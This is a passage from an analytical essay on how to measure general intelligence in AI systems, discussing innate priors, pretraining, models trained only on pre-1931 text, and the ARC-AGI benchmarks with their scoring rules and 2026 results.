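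He later clarified that scaling will continue to bring improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). In the interview he says he has ideas about what makes people such good learners but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work. Results from *Learn2Play Bench* suggest that ordinary files and records can already supply some of what is missing, at least for a game that an agent plays ten times.

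## Learning without knowledge built in for the domain

Fast learners often start with a lot of relevant knowledge, as EMPA did on its video games. Some people therefore want to call a system general only to the extent that it learns domains for which neither its designers nor evolution prepared it. Under this definition, building comb doesn't count toward a bee's generality, and learning calculus counts more toward a person's than learning to walk.

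To make this exact, let *N* be the set of domains in which a system has no domain-specific prior. Its generality is the share of *N* that it can learn:

*U*(*θ*, *n*) = (Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> over domains in *N* with *s*<sub>d</sub>(*n*) ≥ *θ*) / (Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> over all domains in *N*)

This is the formula for learnable range, restricted to *N* and divided by the total weight of *N*. Without the division, extra knowledge could lower a system's score. Suppose a machine can learn all ten domains on a list from scratch, and an engineer then builds in complete knowledge of plumbing, one of the ten. Plumbing drops out of *N*, but the machine can still learn all nine remaining domains, so its score stays at 1. However, the division also lets a machine with built-in knowledge of 999 domains score 1 by being able to learn the only other domain on the list, so the score means little unless *N* is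 large. Because each system has its own *N*, a fair comparison of two systems has to use domains that are new to both.

An engineer can test whether a prior is domain-specific by removing it and observing in which domains the program's performance gets worse. Deleting a program's table of chess openings harms only its chess, while deleting its memory of the last few seconds makes it worse at nearly everything. Many priors fall between these extremes. A sense of direction helps sailors and surveyors but not accountants, so an examiner has to decide how specific a prior must be to disqualify a domain.

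The definition can't require a system to have no priors at all. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. For a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting connections after a reward. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that *a* can't be zero, because every learner needs some assumptions. Even a plain neural network has a built-in assumption that similar inputs usually have similar outputs. This assumption is useful in medicine, law and chess, so it doesn't count as knowledge built in for any one of them.

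### What infants start with

Chollet took the innate knowledge that his ARC puzzles assume from *Core Knowledge*, a theory developed largely by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In his summary, it covers four things:

- *Objects* hold together as they move, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect one another only by contact.
- *Agents* have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one shape keeps following another, we assume a chase.
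- *Numbers* of things, when small, can be compared, added and subtracted, whether we see the things or hear them.
- *Geometry* includes distance, direction, and the difference between inside and outside.

In an email that Marcus quotes, Spelke counts at least six systems. She separates social beings from agents with goals, and the geometry used to navigate from the geometry used to recognise shapes. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with many systems would have trouble working out which one to use.

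Much of the evidence comes from what infants expect at different ages. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) summarises some of it. At two months, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes. At three to five months, they start grouping things by similarity. Until about 18 months, they can't tell a cliff from a step they could walk down.

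Infants can learn something in two months, so studies of newborns are stronger evidence that a prior is innate. Marcus cites experiments in which newborn babies distinguished speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and newborn chicks distinguished the movements of living things from other movements. In another, human fetuses late in pregnancy responded differently to face-like patterns and to the same patterns upside down. These results make it hard to believe that animals start as blank slates, but they cover only a few abilities and are not evidence of others, such as that babies can add.

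Core Knowledge helps in so many domains that it disqualifies few of them as evidence of generality, but it does affect what people find easy to learn. Chollet notes that people are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions. But mathematicians can work in four dimensions by using algebra instead of visualizing the shapes. So on this definition, four-dimensional geometry is better evidence of human generality than jigsaw puzzles are.

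### A video game without familiar cues

Dubey and colleagues used a video game to measure how much adults rely on prior knowledge. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. The researchers told players none of this. They then made versions with the same structure and shortest route, but with some of the familiar cues hidden or changed. They recruited 120 people for each version, and each person could play only once.

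| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as fire for a ladder | 6.1 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
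| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues above are hidden | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty of the last version, because many players gave up and the researchers limited play to 30 minutes.

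Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, matter more than specific knowledge, such as what keys are for. Their figures only partly support this. The 7.7 minutes for the version with decoys includes the effect of losing the specific knowledge, because that version also used plain blocks. Replacing the pictures with blocks added 2.5 minutes and multiplied the time by 2.4. The decoys added another 3.4 minutes but multiplied the time by only 1.8. The general prior therefore matters more only if we compare added minutes rather than multiples, though it is clearer that people rely on both.

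The researchers also tested a learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. People finished that game in about 3,000 key presses, while the program needed about 4 million. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves, or the difference between platforms and empty space made no significant difference to the program. But when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to the design of its neural network, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen. So even this program had a prior. The program's results are averages of its successful runs only.

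People's visual knowledge doesn't seem to explain their whole advantage over the program. People without any of the visual cues finished the larger game in 20 minutes. At the rate people pressed keys in the small game, about 3,000 a minute, that is 60,000 presses, less than a sixtieth of the actions the program needed for the small game. People may simply be better learners, but they also still had other prior knowledge, including how gravity works, what the arrow keys do and that games have goals. When the researchers made a version that took away several of these priors as well, they had great trouble finishing it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

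Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. Another game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### How blank a slate AlphaZero was

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of each game except its rules. This description is fair compared with Stockfish, because AlphaZero had none of the chess knowledge that Stockfish's programmers built in. They chose which features of a position to reward, such as a safe king or a good pawn structure, and supplied a library of openings and a table of perfect moves for endings with six or fewer pieces.

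Marcus replied that DeepMind's programmers had built in a great deal. His list covers both AlphaZero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and some items are much more specific than others. Later results show that DeepMind could remove several of the items on his list.

| What the programmers supplied | Where it helps | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the game | That game | MuZero learned to play as well as AlphaZero |
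| The symmetries of a Go board | Go and a few similar games | AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 |
| Moves described by how the pieces travel | Chess or shogi | In chess, a plain list of moves worked almost as well but trained more slowly |
| Network layers suited to a grid | Board games, photographs, maps | AlphaZero kept them |
| A search through possible moves and replies | Games and other planning problems | MuZero kept it |

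The rules are the most important piece of built-in knowledge because they are useless outside one game. Marcus pointed out that people can quickly learn the rules of a new game, whereas AlphaZero could not learn them and depended on its programmers to supply them. Within two years, DeepMind removed this dependence with MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero learns to predict rewards, good moves and likely outcomes, then searches using those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

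MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had thought that search was of little value in those games, and that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than a system for just one of them. MuZero used search for both and needed less knowledge of the board games than AlphaZero did.

Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. But most of the priors DeepMind could remove were domain-specific, and the search and network layers that remained are useful in many domains. MuZero's learning algorithm therefore does well by the definition, at least within games. Marcus also had a good point about flexibility. A person who knows Go can try to lose on purpose or play on a board of a different size, but Marcus expected AlphaZero to need retraining for either.

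A person who takes up chess also gets the rules from someone else, usually in a few minutes of explanation. We would call that explanation experience, yet when programmers write the same rules into AlphaZero, we call them a prior. The information is much the same, but the person has to understand the explanation and turn it into legal moves, while AlphaZero's programmers did that work for it.

### Pretraining as prior or experience

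Pretraining makes this ambiguity much more important. Suppose a language model reads ten trillion words in pretraining and then learns to fill in an unfamiliar legal form from 50 examples. A lawyer who has read and heard 300 million words in her life also needs 50 examples. If an examiner starts counting at the first form, the two learn equally fast. If the examiner counts from the start of pretraining and from the lawyer's birth, the model has needed more than 30,000 times as many words. It would be unfair to count from the first form for the model but from birth for the lawyer, which would make the model look far quicker than any human.

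Whether pretraining counts as priors or experience can matter a lot in Chollet's formula, even though the formula penalizes both. Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 1,000 bits. The pretraining text contains 6,000 relevant bits, with much repetition, and the model absorbs 600 of them. It then learns the remaining 400 from examples without waste.

| How the examiner counts pretraining | *P* + *E* | Highest possible *GD* | Highest possible score |
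|---|---|---|---|
| As a prior | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| As experience | 0 + 6.4 = 6.4 | 1 | about 0.16 |

If pretraining is a prior, the formula penalizes the model only for the 600 bits it retained. Classifying pretraining as experience adds a penalty for all the information in the training data that the model did not retain.

A good argument for treating pretraining as a prior is that it finishes before the task begins. The model then learns the task from its current input while its parameters stay fixed, much as people learn plumbing without changing their genes. The ability to learn from examples in the input also develops during pretraining, as the human ability to learn developed through evolution. Pretraining happens once, and people may then use the model for millions of tasks. An office deciding how many sample forms to supply therefore has no reason to count the ten trillion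 words of pretraining text.

The argument for treating pretraining as experience is that it is learning from data. The network starts with random parameters, and training adjusts them to predict text, including textbooks, court judgments and worked exam answers, which people spend years studying. If a student had read every past paper, we wouldn't attribute her quick progress in the exam to natural talent. Calling pretraining a prior would also let a developer make a slow learner appear fast by training it on a million legal forms, calling this part of pretraining, and then reporting that the model needs only one more example.

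This last point seems decisive for comparing how well people and models learn. An examiner making that comparison should count both pretraining and a person's life from birth as experience. Treating pretraining as a prior makes more sense when the aim is to predict how much new data a finished model will need.

### The genome and pretraining

Defenders of language models sometimes reply that evolution was a kind of pretraining for people. Over billions of years, natural selection acted on vast numbers of animals and preserved the genes that worked. If we ignore that pretraining when we assess a child, it may seem unfair to count a model's training text against it.

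The human genome is far too small to hold anything like what a language model learns in pretraining. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four and so carrying 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much. The genome also can't specify the brain's connections one by one, because there are perhaps 100 trillion of them and it has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. If about 5% of our DNA differs from a chimpanzee's, whatever genetic advantage lets people learn law and calculus fits into roughly 40 megabytes.

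The genome also differs from pretraining text in what it contains. Chollet describes evolution as an extremely narrow channel for information about the world. It can record only what affects survival and reproduction and stays the same for a very long time. Objects have always fallen, so genes could come to reflect this. No gene could have adapted to tax law, but pretraining text contains entire books about it.

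A small genome can still make a large difference to learning. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, yet changing a few lines of it can determine whether the model learns anything. The genome may be more like this training program than like the finished parameters. On that analogy, pretraining corresponds to childhood and schooling, which supports counting pretraining as experience too. The analogy is imperfect, since children need far fewer words than models do, and evolution may have given them a better learning method or more useful priors.

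Marcus calls the claim that evolution is just another form of learning one of the weakest replies to his argument. He thinks it stretches the word so far that we might as well say rock formations are a product of learning. In his view, evolution builds machines that contain prior knowledge and is not an alternative to having it. Even if we counted evolution as experience, it would be hard to count it only for people, since people with evolved brains designed language models and wrote the text the models learn from. If we counted it for both, the models would still have pretraining as additional experience.

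Under the definition based on domain-specific priors, what pretraining contains matters more than what we call it. A model trained on millions of Python programs is prepared for Python either way, and its developers prepared it by choosing the text, even if none of them wrote a rule about Python. The untrained network and its training program, however, contain hardly any knowledge of particular domains, and the network can learn French, law and Python from text alone. It is therefore very general by this definition, though it learns slowly. Testing whether the *finished* model is general in the same way requires a domain that its training text didn't cover.

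### Models that have read only old text

One way to guarantee that a model has no built-in knowledge of a domain is to train it only on text from before the domain existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

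Levine and colleagues tested whether a model trained on old text could learn the programming language Python from examples in its input. They compared old-text models of several sizes with matching models trained on the web, giving each model 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their only correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a single plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but with 100 attempts it could also have been luck.

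The comparison suggests that prior knowledge of Python largely explains why modern models learn new Python tasks quickly. Poor data could explain part of the difference, because computers had transcribed the old pages from scans, often badly. In separate experiments, models trained on such transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. But talkie and its twin did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, so bad transcription is unlikely to explain the whole gap in programming.

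Hassabis has proposed a much harder test of the same kind. As Levine and colleagues describe it, an examiner would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version with special relativity and a 1905 cutoff, and quotes Hassabis's view that current systems "clearly can't" pass. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he still regards the test as a way to recognise AGI, which he now expects within two to three years.

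If a model passed this test, its developers could hardly have supplied the answer in its training text. But the test is a poor minimum standard for general intelligence, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed it. It also covers only one domain, and the training text would provide a good deal of preparation. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The examiners would also know the answer, and might give it away through their questions or their choice of results. If a model proposed 10,000 theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have contributed about 13 bits of information to the discovery.

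Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of passing the test. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity as a statistical pattern, and he couldn't deduce its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He needed an intuitive leap from experience to new axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, and that models of the physical world might help with the leap. This plausibly explains why the test is hard, but one historical case is weak evidence that language models can never pass it. The distinction between deduction and leaping is also less sharp than the argument requires. Mathematicians often have to invent a new concept or construction before they can find a proof, and AI models now prove new results.

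Attempts so far have used small models. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. A failure at this size is weak evidence that a larger model would fail, and a larger model needs more text. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though an earlier cutoff would leave less text.

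Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some old books have modern introductions, and some modern documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and they admit that this influenced its behaviour. A few facts about Roosevelt make little difference to a test of Python, but a single later physics textbook in the training data could ruin the test that Hassabis proposed.

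In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid the need for old text by rewriting landmark scientific discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, then testing whether a model can reconstruct the solution. Examiners can therefore test the strongest current models, but a model that has read about a discovery hundreds of times may recognise it even without those terms.

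## What the ARC tests of learning efficiency found

An examiner can invent tasks that no text describes, instead of keeping later knowledge out of a model. Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles are meant to measure how well a system learns a new rule from very little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since published two harder versions. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1% on the third version, and by November one of them had scored 100%.

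### Finding a rule from a few examples

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the rules rely only on Core Knowledge, such as what counts as an object or as the inside of a shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't succeed just by memorising old answers.

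People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take longer because they often combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle within two attempts, but the average person solved only 60% of the puzzles, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

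Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, improving from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, but ARC Prize tested it on 100 private ones.

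o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which came out three months later. This version stayed difficult for less time than the previous one. By December 2025, the start-up Poetiq had solved 75% of the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 and some extra software, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which programs work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

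Training on puzzles like those in the tests probably explains some of this progress. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble ones the model has practised, so it has done much of its learning before the test begins.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

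### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are, or how to win. The instructions to AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine in harder ways.

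ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the games. Its designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so players couldn't use the kind of cues that helped people so much in Dubey's video game. The studio considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. It also aimed for levels that a player choosing moves at random would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for first levels.

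Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

ARC Prize measured human performance by recruiting members of the public in San Francisco and giving each person one attempt at each game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

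This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Individual people did much worse. ARC Prize's table for the public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning speed in actions. If people typically finish level *l* in *h*<sub>l</sub> actions and the agent takes *a*<sub>l</sub>, the agent's score for that level is

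*S*<sub>l</sub> = (*h*<sub>l</sub> / *a*<sub>l</sub>)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason or run programs between moves for any length of time.

Later levels count for more. The score for a game with *L* levels is

*E* = (1 × *S*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *L* × *S*<sub>L</sub>) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

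Suppose an agent takes twice as many actions as a human on each of the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the fifth. It earns 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 2.5 points out of 15, or about 17%. The paper uses five levels in its examples, although the public games have six to ten. The overall score is the average across all games.

ARC Prize originally based its human baseline on the second-best player on each level. But on at least one level, a wrong early guess could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, so a lucky player could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match. ARC Prize then switched to the median player, or the slower of the two middle players when the number is even. The paper gives the example of the third-fastest of four or five people who finished, though its term for this player, "upper-median best", may suggest someone better than average.

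However, the median covers only people who finished the level, so a typical person scores well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

The limit on each level's score is harder to pin down. ARC Prize raised it from 100% to 115% so that a player who is quick on most levels can make up for a poor result on one. The paper's text gives the same limit, but its formula applies the limit before squaring:

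*S*<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, *h*<sub>l</sub> / *a*<sub>l</sub>)²

The paper's formula would allow a level score of 132%. Two papers by other researchers, *VISTA* (2026) and *Schema* (2026), limit the level score itself to 115%, so the formula is probably a mistake. The difference could noticeably change a game's score. Suppose an agent easily beats the human baseline on the first four of five levels but takes 1.5 times as many actions as people on the last. With a limit of 115%, it scores 91% for the game. With the paper's formula, the total is 103%, but a separate rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so the agent scores 100%.

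Another rule may lower some scores more than ARC Prize suggests. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes this long earns at most 4%. But a model has to finish each level to reach the next. If a model needed six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels and could match people on the other four, it would score 94% without the cut-off and 0% with it.

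### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, ARC Prize tested four leading models on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.5%, and the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. A much simpler program had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview competition the year before. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of them as it could. The preview games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the leading models did surprisingly badly for systems that could write software.

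OpenAI found one reason in July 2026. The standard *harness*, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

OpenAI changed the harness so that its GPT-5.6 Sol model kept its reasoning and summarised old material when its context window filled up. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Its official score on the semi-private games, with the standard harness, was 7.8%.

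Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as long as they are open to all customers and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if different companies use different settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses a company's own methods for preserving a model's reasoning.

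In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. The table includes the figures Faisal gives from ARC Prize's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
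|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the easier public games |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

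Astra's notes partly show how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where things were, what each control did and which steps it planned next. In a separate test where it could write and run programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved.

The December competition results came from much smaller computers. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard and ran a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tried a few actions at a time to test its guesses about the rules, and recorded in files what it had confirmed or ruled out. It learned each new game only through these files and its current input, with no training on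 the test games.

### How much the harness contributes

Critics of the 99.9% result focused on the adapter. Constantin (2026) contrasted that result with the standard score of 62.7% in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter clearly raises the score a great deal, since Astra's lowest score with it, 96.7%, was far above its best score without it. But a better harness can't explain most of the progress since July, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, and on easier games.

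The adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person halfway through a game remembers their plan, and few people would do well if they forgot their reasoning after every move. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write in its notes.

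Researchers at Duke University built a harness that contains advice about particular games. They designed it around three of the public games, and ARC Prize tested it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. These results suggest that the harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, and that its designers deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%.

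More general methods can also produce very high scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games this way. However, if a model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran the game again with the stronger model and kept the higher score, while the human testers had only one attempt.

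Researchers also disagree about what the low scores in March measured. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke results that models could read the grids well enough, since they could win with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. A model may receive each screen as 4,096 numbers, while people see shapes immediately. If perception was the main obstacle, the early scores understated how well the models could learn once they understood what was on the screen.

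### What the count of actions leaves out

The score doesn't directly measure how much computation a model uses. Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they finished. Both are imperfect measures of effort, because the first is a commercial price and the second is mostly payment for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

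Extra computation can sometimes raise scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared four agents across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, and in every combination the agents that scored higher also cost more. But Astra's adapter runs scored far higher than its standard runs and cost less. Ranking systems by cost instead of actions could still put people well ahead.

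The score also leaves out everything a model learned before the game. Limiting the games to Core Knowledge doesn't fully solve this, because other knowledge, such as how to test a guess or what kinds of rules designers tend to invent, can still help. If pretraining and a person's earlier life both count as experience, Astra's low number of actions doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person.

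This problem gets worse if a developer trains a model on large numbers of imitation games, which ARC Prize warned in its paper could happen. ARC Prize's official results are supposed to cover only models without special preparation, but outsiders can't easily check what a company trained its model on. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that the public knew little about how the model works. If Astra practised on thousands of similar games, its score shows that it can apply that practice to new mechanics, but without such practice the score is evidence of a much more general ability to learn.

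Small models trained from scratch avoid most of the uncertainty about pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. By December, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A model about 50 times larger had won the 2025 competition with 24% on a separate set of hidden puzzles.

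Vakde's model learned from very little data, but it can only do ARC puzzles. The model would score close to zero on Chollet's formula if the score were averaged over the tasks that matter to people. Its developer also knew exactly what kind of task it would face.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger show how much a developer's knowledge can contribute to an ARC score. Their program has no neural network, but they gave it ways to recognise patterns based on Core Knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time for each. A good ARC score is therefore much better evidence of generality when it comes from a system that wasn't built for ARC.

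### Whether Astra met ARC Prize's definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its paper set a narrower goal for ARC-AGI-3 of matching or exceeding people's action efficiency on hidden games the system had never seen. GPT-6 Astra met that goal on the semi-private games when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim Astra was AGI.

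Its main reason is that the games have a narrow format. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal. Most human skills aren't like this. A plumber, for example, has to deal with hidden pipes and customers who change their minds.

GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 55 semi-private games. If we treat these as a random sample of the games that ARC Prize's studio might make, we can be 95% confident that the model would finish at least 94% of further games from the same source. The calculation doesn't cover other kinds of tasks, such as plumbing. Marcus called the result impressive but said the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

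Some people think this caution unfairly raises the standard for AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent experts of pushing the definition towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus. He helped develop the definition that Hendrycks's group published, but later emphasised ten requirements from a bet, several of which go well beyond what an educated adult can do.

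ARC Prize has a good defence against the same charge, because it said beforehand that a high score would not prove AGI. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* quotes Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for ARC-AGI-3, as saying, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." He added that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI did not exist.

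These two claims can both be right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is AGI, and that any AGI would certainly pass the test. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the new estimate depends on how often a model that *isn't* AGI would also pass:

| Chance that a model that isn't AGI would pass | Chance that the model is AGI, after it passes |
|---|---|
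| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 83% |

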